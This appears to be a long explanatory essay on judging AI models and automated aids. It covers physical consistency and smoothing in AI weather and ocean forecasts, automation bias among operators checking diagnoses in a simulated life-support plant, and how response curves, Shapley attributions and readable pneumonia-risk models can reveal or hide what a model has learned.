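McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues compared ten physics-based models, six AI models and three hybrids of the two. The protocol called for 122 ten-day forecasts from each, starting three days apart throughout 2024, a year largely absent from the AI models' training data. To measure smoothing, they split the day-10 winds at a height of roughly 10 km into patterns of different sizes and compared the kinetic energy at each size with that in ECMWF's estimate of the actual weather.

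All six AI models had much too little energy in patterns smaller than about 2,000 km. The China Meteorological Administration's model had too little in patterns smaller than about 8,000 km, and it also had the lowest temperature errors after day 7. Its developers trained it on forecasts up to ten days ahead, when much of the weather is unpredictable and smoothing reduces the error most. The German weather service's model, trained only on three-hour forecasts, kept the most energy of the six, but its errors grew faster. It also has a finer grid and different training data, so the length of the training forecasts may not explain the whole difference.

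Ranking the models by their errors late in the forecast would thus put the smoothest one first. However, these results do not show that its variables conflict, because a smooth pressure map can have smooth winds that match it. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues have so far reported basic errors and smoothing. Their planned checks include energy budgets and the consistency of physical processes.

Zu and colleagues directly tested relations between variables in 120 daily forecasts for the north-western Pacific between January and April 2026. Skyocean's currents were the least consistent with its sea surface, but the three AI models' errors in the currents themselves generally differed by less than 5%. For a ship's navigator who wanted only the current, the mismatch would have been little reason to avoid Skyocean.

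Skyocean's training data may explain the mismatch. The model learned temperature, salinity and currents from one reconstruction of the ocean, and sea level from a separate satellite product. If the two sources disagree slightly, a model that reproduces each well will also reproduce the disagreement. Zu and colleagues suggest that using the satellite product may also have improved Skyocean's sea-level scores, but they did not test whether it caused the mismatch.

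The models ranked differently on the layering of the water. The table gives the share of the water, down to 644 m, with strong reversals, where denser water lay above lighter water:

| Model | Reversed on day 1 | Reversed on day 7 | Mismatch between currents and sea level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenhai | 0.5% | 2.7% | about 0.10 m/s throughout |
| Skyocean | between 1.0% and 1.5% | between 1.0% and 1.5% | 0.18 m/s, falling to 0.14 |
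| ST-base | 3.3% | 2.6% | 0.11 to 0.12 m/s |

Wenhai had the best match between currents and sea level, but its layering deteriorated more than fivefold in a week. Calling a model "physically consistent" therefore means little without specifying the relation and how far ahead the forecast reaches. The same applies to atmospheric models. Zu and colleagues cite Bonavita (2024), who found that Pangu-Weather did not conserve the total mass of the atmosphere and that GraphCast had anomalous variations in water vapour.

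### Does correcting one variable improve the others?

A model might keep its variables consistent by reproducing familiar combinations, yet not respond sensibly when one variable changes. Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026) tested four AI weather models for this in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*. They let each model run freely for 30 days, until its forecast had little to do with the actual weather. For the next 30 days, they replaced its temperatures every six hours with values from a reconstruction of the real weather, without replacing its winds or pressures.

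Because warmer layers of air are thicker, correct temperatures determine much of the pressure pattern, which constrains the winds. If a model has learned these links, correcting the temperatures should reduce its other errors. The table gives the reduction in error about 5.5 km above the ground, compared with a run without corrections, at four latitudes from 2° to 60° N. A negative value means the error grew.

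| Model | Height of the pressure level | West–east wind at 2° N | West–east wind at 14° to 60° N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 66% to 82% | 52% | 33% to 52% |
| Prithvi WxC | 41% to 68% | 31% | 44% to 52% |
| FourCastNet V2 | 19% to 40% | 6% | 23% to 35% |
| GraphCast | −162% to 5% | −9% | −11% to 15% |

In three of the models, correcting the temperatures also improved both pressure and wind. Aurora's wind improved most near the equator, where the geostrophic relation fails, so the improvement cannot have depended on that relation alone. In GraphCast, correct temperatures made the pressure pattern worse at three of the four latitudes.

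For the GraphCast results in the table, Diggikar and colleagues left the 11 highest levels uncorrected. When they corrected all 37 levels, the model became unstable, and by day 60 it predicted a wind of almost 1,900 m/s near the South Pole. Any forecaster would reject that value, but the smaller errors in the table are harder to notice.

These results are better evidence of how the models respond to altered temperatures than of how well they make everyday forecasts. Forecasters do not use a 60-day run as a daily forecast, and the procedure repeatedly gives a model true temperatures alongside unrelated winds, a combination that was probably absent from its training data. All the runs also began on the same date, 1 February 2023. GraphCast could fail this test and still produce consistent forecasts for the next three days when nobody replaces its temperatures. The test matters more to someone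 who wants to use a model to predict what would happen if an observation changed.

### Optimising for a relation that forecasters name

The researcher's offer at the workshop was reasonable for relations that people can write down. ECMWF's developers dealt with two of them in their AI model, AIFS. The earlier version often predicted negative rain. It also predicted convective rain, the part produced by rising warm air, separately from total rain, so the part sometimes exceeded the whole. The current version sets any negative total to zero and computes convective rain as

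convective rain = h(c) × total rain

where c is a number the network produces and h raises it to 0 if it is negative and lowers it to 1 if it is larger than 1. If c is 1.3 and the total is 4 mm, convective rain is 4 mm and can never be more.

The new version's rain forecasts were roughly as good as the old version's had been one day closer to the event. The new version also had more training data and other changes, so the developers retrained it without the limit on total rain to isolate the limit's effect. In tests on the summer of 2023, most of the improvement disappeared. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* suggests that the limit makes dry weather easier to learn. With the limit, any negative number counts as zero, so the network doesn't have to produce exactly zero in both the Sahara and a town just outside a shower.

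Enforcing a physical limit also made forecasts more accurate in this case. But the retraining experiment tested only the limit on total rain, not the link between total and convective rain, so it is weak evidence that enforcing relations between variables improves accuracy. The developers did not constrain mass or energy.

The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, and the Alan Turing Institute tried to reduce blurring in their model, FastNet. The squared error from the earlier example can also be written as

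(a − A)² + 2aA(1 − r)

The left-hand term penalises the wrong strength and the right-hand term the wrong position. Because the position penalty shrinks with a, a model can reduce it by weakening every feature whose position it cannot predict. FastNet's developers changed the training to penalise errors in strength at each scale and remove the reward for blurring. The Met Office's 2026 announcement, *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts*, presents this as a way to keep small features crisp. The technical paper, *FastNet* (2025), adds that the change can worsen the model's root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. The formula predicts this, because a map with full-strength features in slightly wrong places incurs the double penalty.

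Developers therefore cannot optimise for everything forecasters might name and have to choose. AIFS's developers acknowledge that more training on multi-day forecasts can improve a model's headline scores but blur its maps, and they call their own setting a subjective compromise.

A model can also satisfy a named metric without becoming useful. For example, a forecast with equal pressure everywhere and no wind is in perfect geostrophic balance. Forecasters may also be unable to name every fault in advance. Few people would have thought to include a metric for the strange stationary waves that a National Weather Service researcher described to Martin and Lin, which appeared in an AI model's humidity and pressure and seemed to come from the structure of the network.

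Hybrid models avoid the need for a complete list. A physics-based model computes all the variables, while the developers steer its patterns larger than about 2,000 to 2,500 km towards an AI forecast. In the comparison by McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues, the hybrids kept far more small-scale energy than the AI models that guided them. Their temperature errors were 0.1 to 0.2 °C larger than those of the AI models, and the Canadian and British hybrids roughly matched ECMWF's physics-based model. For a flood or air-quality model, the benefit of inputs that come from one set of physical equations outweighs the slightly larger errors.

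### Would consistency have exposed the errors in record-breaking weather?

Forecasters most need a warning about a bad prediction when the weather is extreme. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025) compared ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model with three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. The research, led by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the University of Geneva, appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026 (KIT, 2026). A value counted as a record if it went beyond anything in the 1979–2017 training data for that place and calendar month (Zhongwei Zhang, slides for *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, 2026). For 2020 alone, this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, according to Physics World.

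The physics-based model had smaller errors for all three kinds of record at nearly every forecast range. The AI models predicted records too rarely, and their forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones. Their errors were larger when the weather broke the old record by more.

Comparing the predicted values with each other would expose some errors of this kind but not others. Suppose the temperature reaches 40 °C and the model predicts 37 °C. If the model has made the whole lower atmosphere three degrees too cool, it should also make the layer between 1000 and 500 hPa about 60 m too thin. The predicted temperature and thickness are then consistent, as they would be on an ordinary hot day, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

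The forecaster has a better chance of noticing the error if only the surface forecast is wrong. On a dry, sunny afternoon, rising and sinking air mixes the lowest kilometres of the atmosphere, and the temperature falls by about 9.8 °C per kilometre. If the model predicts 25 °C at 1,500 m, the air at sea level should be about 40 °C, so a surface forecast of 37 °C looks too low. The calculation does not apply under cloud or in a sea breeze, so the forecaster also has to know that the air will be well mixed. The published comparison assessed temperature and wind errors separately, so it does not establish how often the AI models' other variables could have been used to detect such an error.

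Current readings may be more useful. Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* reports that the gap between the AI and physics-based models was widest at short range, when forecasters have the most relevant observations. If a model predicts 33 °C at 11 a.m. and a maximum of 37 °C, but the thermometer reads 36 °C then, the forecaster has good reason to raise the maximum.

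In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) dispute the wider conclusion that physics-based models are better at extremes. They tested AI models that produce a range of possible outcomes. In every region and at every lead time they considered, these models predicted heat extremes over land better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points. The AI models also missed fewer records, and observations from weather stations confirmed the results.

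Wessel and colleagues argue that many earlier comparisons were unfair because the single forecasts had different targets. Suppose tomorrow's maximum will be 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C, each with the same probability, and the record is 41 °C. A model trained on squared error predicts the average, 39 °C, so it doesn't predict a record even if it has learned the probabilities perfectly. A single run of a physics-based model is meant to simulate one of the possible outcomes, so it would predict a record about a quarter of the time. A probabilistic model can report the 25% chance.

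This is a good but probably incomplete explanation of why the older AI models predicted too few records. At short range the possible outcomes lie close together, so averaging them should do little harm, yet that is where the AI models did worst by comparison. They may also have been unable to extrapolate beyond their training data. At longer ranges, averaging lowers a model's root-mean-square error and could partly hide this weakness. Wessel and colleagues tested different models, and only on heat, so their results don't show whether the older models could extrapolate or how newer ones handle record cold and wind.

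With a probabilistic model, a forecaster should compare temperature with humidity, or wind with pressure, inside each scenario rather than in the average of the scenarios. The average can have a relative humidity of 120% even if every scenario is physically possible, so a conflict there is not evidence against the model. Checking each scenario is still necessary because, as the Met Office points out, running a model many times does not guarantee that each forecast has a realistic structure.

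## Whether plant operators cross-check automated diagnoses

Experts can use a known relation between variables to check a diagnosis only if they look at the variables' values. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) measured how often people look at such values after an automated aid has given them a diagnosis. They used AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system keeps the cabin's oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within their target ranges until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An alarm then comes on, and the operator has to identify the fault and order the right repair.

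The aid displays a diagnosis along with the alarm. The operator can verify it by opening tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values, each of which disappears after ten seconds. A repair takes a minute. If the operator orders the wrong one, the alarm stays on and the operator has to keep the plant stable by hand until the right repair is complete. The operator must also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute, so checking a diagnosis takes time from other work, as it would on a real shift.

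Because every reading needs a click to open, the researchers could see from the computer's log which ones a person had opened before ordering a repair.

### Telling a leak from a blocked valve

A simplified example shows why some readings matter more than others. Suppose an oxygen valve normally passes 10 litres a minute from a tank to the cabin, and a meter measures the flow that reaches the cabin. The graph of cabin oxygen is falling, and the aid's diagnosis is a leaking valve. Oxygen is conserved, so

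loss from the tank = flow into the cabin + leak

The operator can compare three possible faults:

| Fault | Graph of cabin oxygen | Flow into the cabin | Loss from the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking valve | falling | 4 litres a minute | 10 litres a minute |
| Blocked valve | falling | 4 litres a minute | 4 litres a minute |
| Defective oxygen sensor | falling | 10 litres a minute | 10 litres a minute |

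A flow of 4 litres a minute rules out the defective sensor, but only the tank level can distinguish the leak from the blockage. After five minutes, the tank will have lost 50 litres if the valve leaks and 20 if it is blocked. The cabin oxygen graph can't distinguish the faults because it looks the same in all three cases.

Psychologists call insufficient checking of an automated system "complacency". To measure it, Manzey and colleagues identified the readings needed to verify each diagnosis beyond doubt, then calculated the share of these that each person had opened. In the example, the necessary readings are the flow and the tank level, so an operator who opens the graph and the flow meter has opened half of them. Both opened readings agree with the diagnosis of a leak, so the operator may feel that the check is complete, but a blocked valve would have produced the same two values.

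In the simulation, most diagnoses take two to four readings to verify. The most complex faults also require the operator to intervene in the plant and see how it responds.

### What happened when the aid was wrong

In the first of two experiments, Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to find and manage faults by hand. Fourteen then worked without an aid throughout. The other 42 used one of three versions of an automated aid: one displayed only a diagnosis, another also listed the actions to take, and the third carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. The researchers told these students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and instructed them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

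While the aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row, the students opened an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings. The figure was 97.6% for simple faults and 91.1% for the most complex ones. Students with the most automated aid still opened most of the readings, but they tended to skip the interventions that the complex faults required.

The aid then displayed a wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. The fault was therefore not especially hard to diagnose, and the aid's wrong diagnosis probably caused most of the errors. Such errors show automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without enough checking or against contrary evidence. Five to seven of the 14 students using each version of the aid showed this bias, and the differences between versions were too small to be meaningful.

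Incomplete checking explains only some of these errors. Seven of the 18 students had left at least one necessary reading unopened. The other 11 had opened every necessary reading, and those readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis.

Only 24 students caught the error, so opening every necessary reading led to the right decision in at most 24 of 35 cases, or 69%.

### Looking without taking it in

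According to the computer's log, students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while the 11 who followed the wrong diagnosis spent no more time than before. Manzey and colleagues suspected that some of the 11 had kept opening readings as a routine but had stopped paying attention to the values.

They tested this idea in a second experiment with 88 engineering students, all using the most automated version. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey explain in *Misuse of automation*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, that only students who passed a 45-minute skills test could take part. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis. They then asked what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the student had opened, and how the important readings related to one another.

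Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not report the readings correctly. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it was much lower than normal. The fourth had opened two readings but could not recall how they were related. Only one of the 11 students could describe all the contrary evidence, and he could not give a clear reason for following the aid anyway.

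A person can therefore follow a wrong diagnosis after checking too little, after looking at the readings without taking them in, or after noticing that the readings disagree with the diagnosis and discounting them. Discounting was the least common of the three in this experiment, but there were only 11 errors, so the proportions are uncertain.

The students answered from memory, which weakens the evidence for inattention. A student who had just accepted the diagnosis might have read the low nitrogen flow correctly and then recalled it as normal, a false memory like those of the pilots in Mosier's simulator study. The timing in the first experiment makes inattention more likely, since people usually linger over a value that surprises them. Also, only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis failed to recall all the necessary readings.

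A rule that operators must open every reading would help those who check too little, but not those who open the readings out of habit. Working out beforehand what the reading should be would probably help these operators more, though none of the experiments tested this. An operator who has noted that a leak would drain 10 litres a minute from the tank is unlikely to overlook a value of 4.

### Training with failures

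All the students in these experiments had heard that the aid could fail. Experiencing a failure had a stronger effect than the warning. In the second experiment, half of the students met a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session. The aid was then right either 5 or 20 times before the final wrong diagnosis. The table gives the number who followed that final diagnosis, out of 22 students in each group:

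| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 20 | 3 | 2 |

Nine of the 44 students who had not yet seen the aid fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. Manzey and colleagues had expected the error to be more common after a longer run of correct diagnoses, but they found no such effect. The run lasted only about two hours, which may be too short for habits to form.

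Among the students who worked through the longer run, those who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92.0%. The early failure also sharply lowered the students' ratings of their trust in the aid. These ratings took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, yet the students checked just as carefully at the end as at the beginning. Trust ratings, like those the forecasters gave to new guidance, may therefore be a poor measure of how much people check.

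Experiencing failures in training seems to protect operators only against the same kind of failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey describe an earlier experiment in which some participants met wrong diagnoses during training. They later verified diagnoses more thoroughly than participants who had only heard that failures could occur. But they did not check the readings more often while the alarm was silent, when a fault might have gone undetected. About a fifth of all participants still followed a wrong diagnosis later.

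Bahner and colleagues then tried the reverse with 24 engineering students, one of whom they excluded for not following the instructions. Some trained with an aid that gave no alarm for two of ten faults, and the rest trained with an aid that detected all ten. Afterwards, when the plant seemed to be running normally, students who had experienced missed alarms opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with about 14 for the others. The first time the aid missed a fault in the test, 18% of the students who had experienced missed alarms in training overlooked it, compared with 80% of the others. By the next missed fault, the others had learned from experience, and the difference had almost disappeared (18% and 22%).

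Training with missed alarms did not protect the students from following a wrong diagnosis. At the end of the test, 74% of them followed one, with almost no difference between the groups. About four in five of these students had skipped relevant readings. They had also checked less on earlier faults, opening 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for the students who caught the error.

Someone who has learned to watch for missed alarms may still accept diagnoses too readily. For example, a pulp mill operator who has seen the kappa model miss a sudden change will not necessarily notice when it identifies the wrong cause.

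*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The experiments support this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two students followed a wrong diagnosis even after an earlier failure. But a reduction from nine students to two would still be valuable in a real plant.

In another experiment with the same simulated plant, 32 students checked automated diagnoses more thoroughly when they were tired. They worked once during the day and once in the early morning after more than 20 hours awake, and opened 92% of the necessary readings when rested and 97% when tired. Seven of the 16 students who received a wrong diagnosis during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who received it at night. The students may have checked more because they knew that they were tired.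 While taking this extra care, they found the work more effortful and reacted more slowly in one of their other tasks.

### Does automation erode the skill needed to supervise it?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised a longer-term problem in her 1983 essay *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a task partly because people do it unreliably, then ask people to supervise the automation and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they do not use, so an operator who has mostly watched a screen will be out of practice when something goes wrong, which is when the job demands the most skill. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of automated plants had learned to control them by hand, but later generations would not.

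Her argument about manual control also applies to knowing how variables are related. An operator who often adjusts the cook learns how far kappa moves when the temperature changes by one degree. If a model makes all the adjustments for ten years, a new operator may never learn this, and would then have no expectation to compare with the model's forecast.

The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues offers a limited test, because all the students worked without the aid for 40 minutes before using it and again afterwards. Students whose aid had left the repairs to them became better at keeping the oxygen within range, while those whose aid had carried out the repairs became slightly worse. However, all three groups diagnosed faults faster than before using the aid.

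Automation therefore affected the skill that students had stopped practising, but not the one they still used to check the aid's diagnoses. This supports Bainbridge's argument and suggests a remedy, since checking can keep diagnostic skill in practice. But the students had used the aid for only two hours, so the experiment cannot show how much skill an operator would lose over several years, or whether occasional checks would maintain it.

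### When a check is worth its cost

An aid can save time even for an operator who checks everything. In the simulation, students with an aid took between 21 and 29 seconds on average to order the correct repair, including the time for checking, and were faster than students without one. Verifying a single diagnosis is usually quicker than working out which of nine possible faults has occurred.

Still, checks take time, and most of them only confirm a correct diagnosis. A check is worth making if

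p q L > c + (1 − p) a F

The left side is what the operator can expect to save by checking, where p is the probability that the diagnosis is wrong, q is the probability that the check reveals the error, and L is the loss from acting on a wrong diagnosis. On the right side, c is the cost of the check, a is the probability that the check leads the operator to reject a correct diagnosis, for example because of a faulty sensor, and F is the cost of rejecting it.

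As an illustration, suppose that each check takes one minute, reveals 70% of wrong diagnoses, and leads the operator to reject 2% of correct ones at a cost of five minutes each. For 1,000 diagnoses the results are:

| Situation | Wrong diagnoses | Loss from each | Minutes saved by checking | Minutes spent on checks and false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fault | 10 | 30 minutes | 210 | 1,099 |
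| Fault with serious consequences | 10 | 300 minutes | 2,100 | 1,099 |
| Unusual plant conditions | 60 | 30 minutes | 1,260 | 1,094 |

For ordinary faults, the objection is correct. Checking all of them takes about five times as much time as it saves, and even at only 15 seconds per check, it would take 349 minutes. The operator should still check when a mistake would be expensive or when the aid is more likely than usual to be wrong, such as after a change of wood supply. A display that made the necessary readings easier to see would lower c and make more checks worthwhile.

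Over the course of the first experiment, students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, but kept opening nearly all of the necessary ones. Manzey and colleagues reasonably regard this as more efficient checking, so an operator who leaves some readings unopened is not necessarily complacent.

The calculation depends on the operator's estimate of p, and a short run of correct diagnoses is weak evidence that p is low. After 18 correct diagnoses in a row, an error rate of 15% is still plausible, because an aid with that rate would have such a run about 5% of the time. By the same standard, an operator would need about 300 correct diagnoses in a row to rule out an error rate of 1% or more. Even then, the estimate would apply only to similar faults under similar conditions. The formula also leaves out the practice an operator gains from checking, so it somewhat understates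 the case for checking.

### Students and working operators

Bahner, Manzey and their colleagues describe in detail several experiments on a simulated plant in which all the participants were engineering students. Most were in their early to mid-twenties, and they had practised for only several hours. Manzey and colleagues consider engineering students fairly similar to the people who operate such systems, but acknowledge that habits that take months or years to develop at work may not appear in a laboratory.

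Professionals make similar mistakes. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. Correct advice from an automated aid improved the pilots' decisions, but wrong advice made them worse than having no aid, mainly because pilots followed it even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. In another simulator study, by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, pilots looked at the indicator for the flight system's mode and still acted as if it were in a different one. Parasuraman and Manzey's review also found automation bias among both novices and experts. Inexperience is thus unlikely to be the main cause. However, the students' error rates, which ranged from about 5% to 74% depending on the experiment and training, don't show how often working operators would make these mistakes.

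None of the experiments in the simulated plant used a machine learning model. The researchers decided in advance when the aid would fail, and they chose failures that the readings clearly contradicted. Judging a kappa forecast is harder for an operator, because a small conflict with the readings may be only ordinary error, and checking more readings may not show whether the forecast is wrong.

Mill operators would also find it harder to learn from the model's failures. A student who ordered the wrong repair found out within about a minute because the alarm stayed on, but a mill operator may have gone home by the time the laboratory result arrives. Unless someone later compares the forecast with that result and tells the operator, the operator may not find out that the model failed, and experiencing failures is what made the students more careful.

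## Judging the relations a model has learned

A mill operator who waits hours for each laboratory result learns only slowly where a kappa model goes wrong. An engineer with access to the model can look for faults sooner by changing one input, such as the dose of cooking chemical, and checking whether the output moves in the right direction.

Changing one input once shows how the model responds in a single case. A response curve shows how it responds over a range of values and many past cases. Feature attribution assigns each input a share of a single prediction. Response curves and feature attribution can both mislead when the inputs are correlated.

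### Computing a response curve

Suppose a model predicts the kappa number from two inputs. One is x, the number of degrees by which the digester has cooled below its normal temperature. The other is z, the number of extra units of cooking chemical. The model's formula is

ŷ = 30 + 1.5x − 4z

so each degree of cooling adds 1.5 to the prediction and each extra unit of chemical subtracts 4. Suppose also that operators have always added one unit of chemical when the digester cooled by 2 °C. The past records then contain only two situations, which we can take to be equally common. In normal running, x and z are both 0 and the model predicts 30. In a cooled digester with extra chemical, x is 2, z is 1 and the model predicts 29.

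To find a point on the response curve for cooling, a program sets x to the same value in every record, leaves z as it was, and averages the predictions:

- No cooling: (30 + 26) / 2 = 28
- Cooling of 1 °C: (31.5 + 27.5) / 2 = 29.5
- Cooling of 2 °C: (33 + 29) / 2 = 31

The curve rises by 1.5 per degree, which is the correct direction. However, four of the six predictions behind it are for combinations that the mill has never recorded, such as a cooled digester without extra chemical, so training could not test the model on them. The formulas 30 − 0.5x and 30 − z also give 30 and 29 in the two recorded situations, so past scores could not distinguish them from the model or from each other. An engineer who knows that cooling raises kappa can still reject 30 − 0.5x, because its curve falls.

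A program can avoid unrecorded combinations by averaging the model's predictions only for records that had each temperature. This gives 30 for no cooling and 29 for cooling of 2 °C, whichever formula the model uses. The line now falls because it combines the effects of cooling and of the chemical that operators added in response. An engineer who read it as the effect of cooling alone would wrongly suspect the model that has learned the correct relation.

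### Computing a feature attribution

The most common approach to feature attribution, according to *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026), uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. A program starts from the average prediction, reveals the inputs one at a time, and records how much each one changes the prediction. Because the change can depend on the order, the program averages over every possible order. The formula, as given by Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, is

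φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where φᵢ is the share of input i, d is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the average prediction when the program knows only those inputs. With two inputs, the share of cooling is

φ(cooling) = ½ [v(x) − v(none)] + ½ [v(x, z) − v(z)]

Take the cooled digester with extra chemical, for which the model predicts 29. The average prediction over the records, v(none), is 29.5. To find v(x), the program keeps the cooling at 2 °C and fills in the dose from all past records, which gives 31, as on the response curve. Keeping the extra chemical and filling in the temperature gives v(z) = (26 + 29) / 2 = 27.5. The shares are then

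φ(cooling) = ½ (31 − 29.5) + ½ (29 − 27.5) = +1.5

φ(chemical) = ½ (27.5 − 29.5) + ½ (29 − 31) = −2

The shares add up to −0.5, the difference between this prediction and the average. An operator could easily misread the +1.5 for cooling. The model adds 1.5 for each °C of cooling, so warming the digester by 2 °C, back to normal, would lower the predicted kappa by 3. The share is only half as large because it compares this digester with the average record, which has 1 °C of cooling.

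The program can also fill in missing inputs using only records that match the known inputs. Every record with 2 °C of cooling has extra chemical, so v(x) and v(z) are both 29. Each input therefore gets a share of −0.25, which makes cooling seem to lower kappa. The table compares the three formulas that fit the records, and each pair of shares lists cooling first, then chemical.

| Formula | Response curve for cooling | Shares, filling in from all records | Shares, filling in from matching records |
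|---|---|---|---|
| 30 + 1.5x − 4z | rises 1.5 per degree | +1.5 and −2 | −0.25 and −0.25 |
| 30 − 0.5x | falls 0.5 per degree | −0.5 and 0 | −0.25 and −0.25 |
| 30 − z | flat | 0 and −0.5 | −0.25 and −0.25 |

Using only matching records gives the same shares for all three formulas, and even gives a share to an input that the formula does not contain. Using all records shows how the formulas differ, but requires predictions for situations that never occurred. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* notes that attribution methods agree when a model simply adds up the effects of its inputs. All three formulas do this, but the table shows that their shares still depend on which records are used, so agreement also requires the methods to treat missing inputs the same way.

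A model with 46 inputs has about 70 trillion sets of inputs to evaluate, so software has to estimate the shares from a sample. *SAGE Intrusion Detection System* (Smith, Acquesta and colleagues, 2021), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, examined several explanation methods and found that none matched the model it was supposed to explain. To reduce computation, the methods assumed that inputs were independent and that their effects combined in simple ways. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) cites a similar problem with medical signals, which are often highly correlated.

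People can misinterpret shares even when they are computed correctly. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a hypothetical doctor who sees how much of a patient's predicted risk of heart disease is attributed to age. The doctor may assume that similar patients of a similar age would have a similar share. If a plot of many patients shows the shares rising with age, the doctor may also assume that getting older raises this patient's predicted risk. Either assumption can be false if the effect of age depends on other inputs.

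### How asthma came to look protective

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the inputs. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

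The team also trained a less accurate model that expressed what it learned as readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Rich Caruana, a computer scientist on the project, recalls that the team asked its doctors about the rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma at once, often directly to intensive care, and this treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

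The computer scientists could see without medical training that the rule was odd, but they needed the doctors to explain it. Asthma is a sensible input for a pneumonia model, so a list of inputs like the one that reassured some forecasters would not have revealed the problem.

An illustration shows why an accurate relation was dangerous. Suppose that 11% of all pneumonia patients die, but only 5% of those with asthma, because they receive intensive care. Suppose also that 20% of the patients with asthma would die if the hospital sent them home. A model that predicts 5% is then correct about

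P(death | asthma, usual treatment)

but the doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs

P(death | asthma, sent home)

If the hospital sends these patients home because the model predicts a low risk, it removes the treatment that made their risk low. An insurer that only wants to predict deaths under usual treatment does not have this problem. Caruana (2022) therefore describes the same model as good for health insurance but says it needs repair before doctors use it to decide treatment.

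The team could have corrected how the neural networks handled asthma, but decided against testing them on patients because nobody could inspect the networks for other harmful patterns. For example, if pregnant women had also received more intensive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see its weight for asthma and change it.

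### Inspecting a whole model

In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the project's datasets with a newer kind of model. For each patient it computes

risk score = baseline + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

and converts the score into a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Each fⱼ is a curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a map for a pair of inputs. The curves are parts of the model itself, so a doctor can read them directly instead of relying on averages over artificial combinations. With a baseline of −2.2, a patient whose other terms add up to zero has a 10% risk. A fever above 41.5 °C adds at least a full point, which raises the risk to 23% or more.

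The dataset covered 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% had died. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, so making the model readable did not reduce accuracy on this dataset. The model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues noticed similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the 1990s project had missed both. They suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more intensive care, and recommended investigating before removing the two terms.

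The curve for heart rate was misleading for a different reason. The data contained no patients with a recorded rate between 40 and 120 beats a minute, yet the curve hardly changed across that range, which a doctor might find reasonable because much of the range is normal. Staff had apparently entered 0 for rates in this range, which they treated as normal, and for rates they had not measured. Caruana and colleagues noticed this only when they compared the curve with the data. A doctor inspecting a curve therefore also needs to know how many patients each part of it is based on.

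The pair terms show that among patients with cancer, risk was highest for the youngest and declined with age, while among patients without cancer, it rose with age. A single curve for age would have combined these opposite trends.

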